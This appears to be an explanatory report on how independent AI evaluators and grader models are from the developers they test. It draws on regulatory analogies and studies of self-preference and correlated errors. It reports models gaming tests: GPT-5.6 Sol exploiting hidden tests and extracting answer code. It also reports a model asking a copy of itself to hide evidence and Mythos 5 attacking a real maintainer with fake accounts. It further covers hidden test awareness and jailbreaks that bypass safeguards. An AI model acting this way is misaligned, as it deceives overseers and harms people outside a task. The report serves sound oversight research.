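Gujarat adopted much the same package in January 2015, according to *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, published by the IGC, a research centre that helped fund the experiment. India's national government followed with the Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. These also assign auditors at random and prohibit conflicts of interest, TaxTMI reports. The Law and Other Things article *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

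### Twice as many inspections

The same researchers tested whether Gujarat could get similar results just by checking more often (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They doubled the rate of government inspections at 480 randomly chosen plants and left it unchanged at another 480. The sample included all the plants in the audit experiment. The officials who set penalties didn't know which group a plant belonged to.

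The extra inspections achieved little. *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that compliance rose by just under 4 percentage points, from a base of 61 per cent, an increase that could plausibly be due to chance. Average pollution barely changed. The estimates from both experiments are too imprecise to prove that honest audits work better than extra inspections, but they give no reason to expect much from more inspections alone.

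The main problem seems to have been which plants the inspectors visited. When the board chose, it visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. It was drawing on knowledge that its own files didn't fully capture. After the experiment, plants that the researchers had found polluting at more than five times the limit received about 0.7 more inspections over the next year than compliant plants, although the board had never seen the researchers' readings. Visits assigned at random didn't use this knowledge and found fewer extreme violators. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. That estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

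Random assignment therefore helped when the plant would otherwise have made the choice, but did harm when the regulator would have. The board still had poor information, and the researchers expect that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

### Two examiners for the same bank

American banking law happens to assign examiners to state-chartered banks in a way that comes close to random assignment. Each bank is examined every 12 or 18 months, with state and federal examiners taking turns, and is rated from 1 (best) to 5. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave the same banks. The study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*.

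Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. Federal examiners could not simply pick the troubled banks, because the law fixes whose turn it is to examine each one. A bank examined by the state one spring will have a federal examiner the next year or soon after, with mostly the same loans and managers, and its health is unlikely to rise and fall in step with the rotation. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), which uses the same rotation to study the financial crisis, tested whether the banks assigned to each kind of examiner were otherwise similar, and the results support treating the assignment as nearly random.

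If a state examiner thinks a bank deserves a 2 and a federal examiner thinks it deserves a 3, the rating will go down and up again every cycle. A single disagreement will therefore produce many downgrades, so the "almost twice" doesn't mean that many banks were in dispute.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues found that banks themselves also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal examiners. A federal examiner's arrival doesn't make a loan go bad, so some of these loans were probably already in trouble.

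Banks that state examiners had treated more leniently were more likely to get into severe trouble later, which suggests that the federal examiners' stricter ratings reflected real problems rather than excessive harshness.

The rotation allows a fair comparison of the examiners but doesn't explain why they differ. In the earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the gap to capture by local industry and some to the examiners' backgrounds. In the 2013 version, they instead emphasized states' concern for their local economies and differences in staff and money. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. A state that goes easy on a bank to protect local borrowers may sincerely believe it is serving the public, in which case its leniency would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. Because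 the two kinds of examiner also differ in resources, the bank study is weaker evidence about incentives than the Gujarat experiment, in which the same firms worked under both sets of terms.

### When nobody can take a second reading

The Gujarat reform relied on being able to check an auditor's reading quickly and cheaply, by sending an engineer to the same pipe ten days later to take another sample. But the colleges used the same methods as the auditors and tested for the same short list of pollutants, so a plant that released a pollutant not on the list could have passed both checks. That mattered little when the main problem was invented numbers, but it would matter more if auditors were honestly overlooking something.

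The risk of a new technology is often much harder to measure a second time. If an assessor estimates that a new design has a one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal failure each year, a second assessor can repeat the analysis but can't observe the true figure. The regulator then has no accurate reading to check the first report against, so it can't pay a bonus for accuracy.

Random assignment and central payment don't require a second measurement, so a regulator could use them for credit ratings, which issuers still mostly pay for, or for evaluations of AI systems. But the package that succeeded in the Gujarat experiment also included re-checks. The experiment never tested random assignment and central payment without them, and its designers doubt that the two would work well alone. A regulator would also need enough qualified assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year,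 whereas three agencies dominated credit ratings.

A regulator could still test assessors by planting known faults, which Duflo and colleagues mention as a theoretical alternative to re-checks. This would expose assessors who don't look for faults or who choose not to report them. It would be much less useful for judging whether assessors can find faults that nobody thought to plant.

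## Experiments in which AI models judge AI models

Researchers can show ten grader models the same answer, change only the author's name, and compare the scores. They have used such tests to check whether a grader is independent of the model it grades, especially when the same company built both.

### How a grader model works

An evaluator instructs a grader model with a written prompt. The prompt usually contains the task, one or more answers and the criteria for judging them, and it specifies the form of the verdict. The evaluator's software then turns the verdict into a score.

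Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used two common formats to test how models judge summaries of news articles. The grader either chose the better of two summaries or rated a single summary from 1 to 5. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. A grader that gave a 60 per cent probability to 4 and 40 per cent to 5 would score the summary 4.4.

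The order of two answers can affect which one a grader chooses. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25 per cent of the time and Llama 2 did so 89 per cent of the time. Chen, Wei and colleagues therefore ran every comparison twice, once in each order, for *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025). They counted an answer as the winner if the grader chose it both times, or chose it once and called a tie the other time. They recorded a tie if the grader chose a different answer each time.

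Evaluators usually check a grader against people who have marked some of the same answers, but people disagree too. For *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs of answers, then excluded one researcher under quality criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 66.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with about 35 per cent expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, meaning they achieved 48 per cent of the possible agreement above chance. Where the two researchers agreed, the AI graders matched them 57 per cent of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched them 42 per cent of the time, so the graders did better than that simple rule but were far from a substitute for people.

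### Whether models favour their own answers

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own answers over others of equal quality. Panickssery and colleagues found signs of it in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. GPT-4 also distinguished its own summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, self-preference rose along with recognition. They suspected that recognition caused the preference, but could not prove it.

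A model might also prefer its own answers because they are better. To test this, Chen and colleagues used maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check which answer was right. Eleven graders compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The models that were best at the tasks were generally also the best graders, and most of their preference for their own answers was justified. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was correct 97 per cent of the time when it chose its own answer.

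But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen still chose its own 86 per cent of the time. Both figures can be true because Qwen's answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose that in 100 cases where only one answer is right, Qwen's is right in 96, and it always chooses its own answer in those. It could then choose its own wrong answer in three of the other four and still judge 97 of the 100 correctly. An evaluator looking for a model's failures cares most about those four cases.

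Even the 86 per cent may not be favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may also struggle to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), but also replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, subtracting the grader's preference for other models' wrong answers left only about 10 per cent of the apparent self-preference. On news summaries, the task from the 2024 study, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's.

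The remainder was larger in stronger models. On a test of general knowledge, it rose steadily from 3 percentage points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested to 19 points in the largest. The figure for the largest model comes from only 50 questions, but the trend matters because evaluators tend to pick the strongest grader they can get.

The correction affects the choice of remedy more than the level of risk. A grader that misses a model's mistake because it lacks the knowledge to spot it does as much harm as one that overlooks the mistake through favouritism, but hiding the model's name can only reduce favouritism.

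*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the name matters, using ten more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model picked 20 story elements from a list of 200, so there was no writing style for a grader to recognise. When the graders were not told which model had made a selection, the researchers found no general self-preference. This result adjusts for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders, and excludes two graders whose scores barely varied.

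The researchers then labelled selections as either the grader's own or another model's, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the grader's own scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models also rated the same action as safer when it appeared to be their own than when it had a neutral label. The effect was strongest for actions they had just generated. Evaluators can avoid much of this bias by removing the labels and running the grader in a separate conversation.

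### Leniency towards related models

An evaluator who avoids using a model to grade itself may still use another model from the same family. Awuni and colleagues tested this with four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Graders from each family compared answers from all four, but no grader judged its own answers.

Qwen's answers were the best overall, so a Qwen grader that often chose them wasn't necessarily biased. To test for bias, the researchers compared how different graders judged the same family's answers. The Qwen grader gave Qwen's answers 62 per cent support, while the other three graders gave them 54 per cent. Across the four families, graders gave their own family an average of 6.7 percentage points more support than the other graders did. The gap did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for people's verdicts on a subset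 of the answers.

Familiarity may explain much of the graders' preference for their own model family. Text from that family was about twice as predictable to them, word by word, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61 per cent. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of a similar family preference among Qwen-based models that judge text about images.

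However, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong sign that leading models were more lenient towards models from their own family. Graders may have less room for favouritism when they look for specific unsafe behaviour than when they choose the better of two answers. The finding doesn't rule out a small bias. A bias of 7 points could easily change the order of two closely ranked models, but it would matter less when judging a blatant safety failure.

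### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

Two models can make the same mistake even if neither favours the other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. In results from 71 models, on questions with three wrong options, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a larger set of results from 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

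Shared training may not explain all of this agreement, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The effect on grading is the same whatever the cause. Suppose a grader has no answer key and accepts any answer that matches its own. If it and the model it grades are both wrong on 20 questions, and 60 per cent of those wrong answers match, it will mark 12 wrong answers as right. If both models picked their wrong answers at random, it would mark about seven as right.

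Overall agreement is a poor measure of this problem, because two accurate models will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond what accuracy predicts:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two unrelated models can agree by both being right or by happening to choose the same wrong option. If their accuracies are a and b and each question has m options, their expected agreement is

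ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(m − 1).

Suppose two pairs of models each agree on 65 per cent of a set of four-option questions. Both models in the first pair are 80 per cent accurate, and both in the second are 60 per cent accurate.

| | First pair (80% accurate) | Second pair (60% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right by chance | 64% | 36% |
| Same wrong answer by chance | 1% | 5% |
| Expected agreement | 65% | 41% |
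| Observed agreement | 65% | 65% |
| Similarity | 0 | 0.4 |

The first pair agree no more than unrelated models would, while the second pair share many of their mistakes. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice, so two models that narrowly favour different options count as more alike than two that confidently disagree.

Goel and colleagues had nine graders mark 39 models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate when the questions were multiple-choice, getting 51 per cent right compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41 per cent. All nine graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. The finding is a correlation, because researchers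 don't know how to make a model less similar to its grader while leaving its abilities unchanged.

Goel et al. and Kim et al. also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. If this trend continues, graders will become less independent of the models they check as those models become more capable.

### Graders from rival developers

Using a rival company's model as the grader may do little to avoid shared mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' set of 71 models, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Two leading models from rival companies may therefore share more mistakes than a strong and a weak model from the same company.

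Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of n members with average correlation r is

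n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best single member 71.8 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in about 9 per cent of cases. The most strongly correlated pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from rival companies.

Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some "errors" may have been reasonable minority opinions. But even where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models' votes were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same weakness in a subject with clearer answers. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right about 91 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98 per cent of the questions,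 but the vote often missed it.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, one of the most recent tests, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) paired 15 open-weight models from five families. They used interpretability tools to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in these pairs still accepted the same 8.9 per cent of false claims, compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family. With another method of reading the models, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

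The gain is small because each model's own error rate also matters. Suppose each of two checkers accepts a fifth of false claims. By the earlier formula, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Halving each checker's error rate instead would reduce it to 4.2 per cent. An evaluator should therefore not switch to a rival's model if that model is a much worse grader.

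Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. An evaluator gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses their errors.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

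Models with a common origin may also share traits that nobody can see in the text they produce. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a "teacher" model to love cats and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the numbers and trained a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named cats.

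Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' common starting point. If a student begins with nearly the same internal settings as its teacher, training it to copy any of the teacher's output can also make its other behaviour more like the teacher's. They found little or no transfer between models with different starting points.

Later studies have had mixed results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of training only a small add-on, as is often done to save money. The effect also depended on the instructions. One student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 13 per cent without them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect after training whole models, though these were very small. They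 also found transfer between models with different origins, but it was usually far weaker.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, could pass on a skill to another copy of itself. Training the student copy on text from a teacher that had been trained to count letters raised the student's accuracy at that task from about 27 to 44 per cent. The same method had almost no effect when the student had a different base model, the general model that developers adapt for particular uses. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students, one Qwen and one Llama, on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and the Llama student in a few per cent.

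An evaluator's grader and the model it checks might be variants of the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the signal behind a trait transfers between two such variants, but more weakly than within one model.

A grader doesn't normally learn from the answers it marks, so marking them should not pass on a trait. But if an evaluator trains a grader on text from the developer's model, perhaps to teach it how to review test records, the grader could pick up a tendency to excuse a certain kind of misconduct. The evaluator might find nothing suspicious in the training text. None of these experiments tested that, and leniency is a more complicated trait than a favourite animal. Still, using a different base model weakens this kind of transfer much more than it reduces shared mistakes, so avoiding the transfer is one of the better reasons to build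 a grader from a rival's model.

### From test questions to real audits

Most of these experiments used short tasks, many with known answers. In a real audit, a grader may have to read a long record of a model's actions and decide whether any of them was deceptive or dangerous. It may do better than it did in the experiments, because noticing that a model deleted a file can be easier than solving a maths problem. But misconduct can also be spread over many harmless-looking steps, which may make the grader less accurate.

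The models in the experiments also weren't trying to fool their graders. A model that hides misconduct could exploit whatever its grader tends to miss, much as a bank can look for borrowers whose risk its credit model understates. Correlations between honest mistakes on test questions can't show how often that would succeed. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

Evaluators could measure their graders' mistakes in real audits by asking people to re-read some of the records, but this works poorly when misconduct is rare. Suppose 50 of 5,000 records contain misconduct and the graders miss five of them. Re-reading 500 randomly chosen records that the graders had passed would take about 170 hours, at twenty minutes each, and would have only about a 40 per cent chance of turning up at least one of the five.

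## What outside AI evaluators borrow from the developers they test

An AI evaluator may borrow much more than a grader model from the developer. The developer supplies the model being tested, and often the model's written reasoning, advice on running it, audit software and the results of the developer's own tests. The evaluator can compare some of these with a substitute, but others exist only inside the company.

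### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR both the final version and a "railfree" version of the model, along with the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. It also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its programming scaffold. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and repeated attempts during a test.

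METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

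Sol often cheated, and METR caught it doing so more often than any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. On some tasks, Sol hid code in an early submission to reveal information about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
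|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The estimates differ so much because METR had few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. If cheating counts as success, the fitted curve reaches a 50% success rate only at task lengths far longer than almost every task in the set. If METR discards the cheating attempts, several of the most informative long tasks have no results. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the task set as "nearly saturated".

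METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

METR's own results were compatible with a horizon of 5 hours or of several years' full-time work, so METR could hardly have used them to find a mistake in OpenAI's scores. The trend gave some protection against such a mistake, but it is least useful for spotting a model that departs from it. METR's judgment was not very independent on this point. Outsiders can re-run public benchmarks once a model is on sale, but they can't repeat tests like OpenAI's, which asks a model to debug 41 real errors from the company's internal research.

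METR relied much less on OpenAI to discover the cheating. It chose the tasks, flagged suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and had several people review those runs. If these methods missed some of the cheating, even the 11-hour figure would be too high.

OpenAI also told METR about cases of misbehaviour inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such cases. The reports do offer some reassurance, but an outside evaluator has no list of incidents to check them against, just as European pesticide regulators had no list of completed studies. METR warned that a later model showing fewer problems might have learned to evade detection, and that an ordinary pre-release test could not rule this out.

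### The model and its history

Evaluators often test a model before the developer has finished it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined a "near-final" version of GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If a developer changes the model afterwards, or supplies the wrong version by mistake, the evaluator can repeat its tests on the released model, but the results will come too late to affect the launch.

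Outside evaluators can't get versions of a model without safeguards on their own, because developers don't release them to the public. Evaluators need these versions because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. An evaluator would notice if a supposedly unrestricted model still refused dangerous requests, but if the model did worse on them without refusing, it would just look less capable.

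Outside evaluators also often have little time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. It found little misbehaviour but did not regard this as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the test was short. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had less than a week.

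Even unlimited time with the finished model might not be enough to evaluate it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes a developer that notices alarming reasoning during training and responds by training the model on nicer-looking examples. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them the model may have learned to write acceptable reasoning without changing its aims. An evaluator who sees only the final version has no record of what the developer removed. Apollo proposes testing intermediate versions of the model, inspecting some training data and reviewing a log of the developer's decisions. Apollo has a stake in the proposal because it hopes to carry out such assessments itself, but it also admits that nobody yet knows how much correction is too much.

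The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran into this limit after a security incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The model had claimed that its targets were simulated.

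To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With more edits, Mythos 5 was more likely to say, when asked directly, that an attack would cause real harm. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. Its alignment training may have worked less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions, but the investigators could not test this without detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

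### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators read it for signs that the model is being deceptive or suspects it is being tested. When a developer withholds this text, a low count of such signs can be meaningless. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36 per cent of cases when it reasoned first and GPT-5 never did, but the evaluators had access to Claude's reasoning and not to GPT-5's.

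An evaluator knows when part of a model's reasoning is missing, but the gaps make it hard to tell whether a new model is better than the last one. AISI could read Sol's full reasoning but not that of the two older models it compared Sol with. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning but not Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

It is harder to notice that complete text has become less informative. Apollo found that Sol wrote about being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have been less aware of the tests, or its text may have shown less of its awareness.

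OpenAI's tests of Astra make the second possibility more worrying. Researchers asked models to follow rules about how they wrote their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among texts of similar length, Astra followed the rules 61 per cent of the time, Sol 16 per cent and GPT-5.5 2 per cent. OpenAI did not find Astra hiding coded messages in its reasoning, but a model that can control the style of its reasoning may also be able to control what it reveals.

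Astra also relies less on written reasoning. AISI estimated that, without writing out any steps, Sol could solve maths problems that take a person 3.6 minutes. Its estimate for Astra was 30 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. A developer can therefore share all of a model's written reasoning and still give evaluators less evidence than it did a year earlier.

### Scaffolds

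A poor scaffold can make a capable model look weak, so a setup guide from the developer is useful. But a mistake in the guide could also lower the score. Evaluators can check for this by running the same tasks with another scaffold.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's scaffolds with those built by developers. Some readers had suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds led it to underestimate models, since developers had put so much work into their own. METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 with OpenAI's Codex. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, and Codex did so in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

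The developers' scaffolds may have done no better because they suit a person who checks in regularly, and no one does during METR's tasks. GPT-5, for example, kept offering to do more work when there was no user to reply. METR's software for connecting the scaffolds was also still rough, and METR tested only one model from each company. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that scaffolds greatly affect performance, although their results depend on which scaffold they chose as a baseline. METR's finding is good evidence that it did not need the developers' scaffolds for those two models on those tasks, but the finding may not hold for later models.

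A scaffold can affect a model's behaviour as well as its ability. METR thinks the scaffold's instructions may influence how often the model cheats, so an evaluator who borrows the developer's instructions might see less cheating than other users would.

### Anthropic's Petri and the models that run it

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program for testing models' behaviour, in October 2025. A researcher describes a scenario, and an "auditor" model acts it out by playing the user and inventing the results of the tested model's actions. A "judge" model then scores the transcript.

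Souly and colleagues built on Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Three of the four models they tested came from Anthropic. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor throughout, even to test itself, because it had done best in early trials. If Claude models share a blind spot, however, the auditor might never create the situation in which the tested model would misbehave.

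The auditor can also rewind a conversation and try again, and it often does so when the tested model refuses or suspects a test. The final attempt may therefore look more natural than the session as a whole, so Souly and colleagues reported results for the last attempt, for any attempt and for the average of all attempts.

AISI's researchers noticed that the scenarios in the borrowed software, Petri, could be unrealistic, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. To imitate Claude Code more closely, they intercepted the program's messages to Anthropic's servers and worked out how its tools behaved. Sonnet 4.5 judged the original Petri transcripts to be more test-like than the improved ones 74 per cent of the time. This result is encouraging, although AISI relied on another Claude model to judge realism.

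The grader flagged a few transcripts as sabotage. People read a sample of these, and every one in the sample was a false alarm. Reading flagged transcripts is a good way to catch false alarms, but it can't reveal sabotage the grader missed.

Borrowed tools matter less when an evaluator finds a problem. In tests of OpenAI's safeguards, AISI received the exact wording of the safety policy and live feedback from the filters. In every round it found "universal jailbreaks", methods that bypass the safeguards for many different requests. Anyone can see that a jailbreak has worked, regardless of who supplied the information used to find it. A report that a model did nothing wrong is easier to doubt, because it depends on the auditor, the grader and how realistic the test was.

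Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI developer controls it. Users could already inspect and change the code, so the move probably matters most for future versions. Evaluators may still choose a Claude model as both auditor and judge, so the move doesn't make those roles independent of Anthropic.

### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its output, evaluators need another way to find out. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers use interpretability tools to try to work out from these numbers what the model is representing or computing.

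One common tool is a probe. A researcher collects activations while the model reads test-like prompts and ordinary ones, then calculates the average difference between the two sets, w. For new text with activations h, the score w·h tends to be higher when the model is representing something it associates with tests. The researcher can also "steer" the model by replacing h with

h − αw,

where α sets the strength of the change. If the model misbehaves more after this, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

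An evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers cannot inspect a model's activations or fine-tune it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should therefore receive both kinds of access, as well as the model's raw reasoning. If a developer steers its own models during tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent tool.

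Apollo's best evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour comes from a project with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the reasoning of the model o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages. This is good evidence, and the researchers could not have gathered it with ordinary access.

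Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview suggests that a model's written reasoning can leave out much of its awareness of being tested. Using probes and a tool that turns activations into words, the company found signs of unwritten test awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent for written awareness. When Anthropic steered the model away from recognising tests, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Outsiders can't repeat the 6.5 per cent measurement without Mythos Preview's activations, so readers have to take it largely on trust.

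An evaluator that borrows only the steering tool could be misled. Suppose the developer's test-like prompts were all more formal than its ordinary ones. The developer's w might then represent formality, and subtracting it would leave the model's awareness of the test intact. The evaluator would see no extra misbehaviour and might conclude that the model behaves well even when it thinks nobody is testing it. With access to activations, the evaluator could calculate w from its own prompts and compare it with the developer's. If it had only a switch from the developer, it could check whether the model writes about tests less often, but it would miss any awareness the model never writes down. Of the kinds of access that Apollo requests, activations would therefore support independent judgment better than a ready-made steering tool.

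Apollo is not neutral here, since deeper access would help its work, but recent tests support its concern. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote about being in a test in about half of Apollo's samples. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of part of their investigation because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

They also warn against dismissing bad behaviour because a model says its surroundings are fake. Mythos 5 said that about real people.

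### Tools from outside the companies

Evaluators can already avoid much of the developers' software. AISI created Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models, and METR uses it. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*, so a developer has also borrowed from a government evaluator. METR has released Hawk, its own platform for running large numbers of tests, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists at least one government unit among Hawk's users.

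Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, makes Docent, a program for searching and summarising long records of a model's actions. Docent uses language models to read the records, so an evaluator still has to consider which models those are and what they tend to miss. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has built tools for reading and steering open-weight models. An outsider needs the developer's permission to apply such methods to a closed model.

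Open-weight models give evaluators the most control. An evaluator can run one on its own computers, keep the same version for years and read all its activations. That makes these models useful as graders and for developing interpretability methods. However, large models are hard to run, and METR relies on outside providers, whose results it must check for stability and correctness. An evaluator also cannot simply build a probe on an open model and use it on a closed one. OpenAI trains activation-based filters separately for each of its own models because the activation patterns differ between models.

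None of these tools replaces the closed model itself, its reasoning or its training history.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have real security concerns. A version of a model without safeguards could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design. The July incident also showed that a model can do harm from inside an evaluator's systems. Developers have had similar trouble, though. OpenAI tightened controls on its own training and testing after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

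Some trade secrets are harder to protect from evaluators than others. Apollo points out that training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so a developer can let evaluators study it on the company's machines and limit how much they take away. But a new training method may fit in a sentence, and evaluators can't forget what they've read, so developers have to rely on confidentiality agreements.

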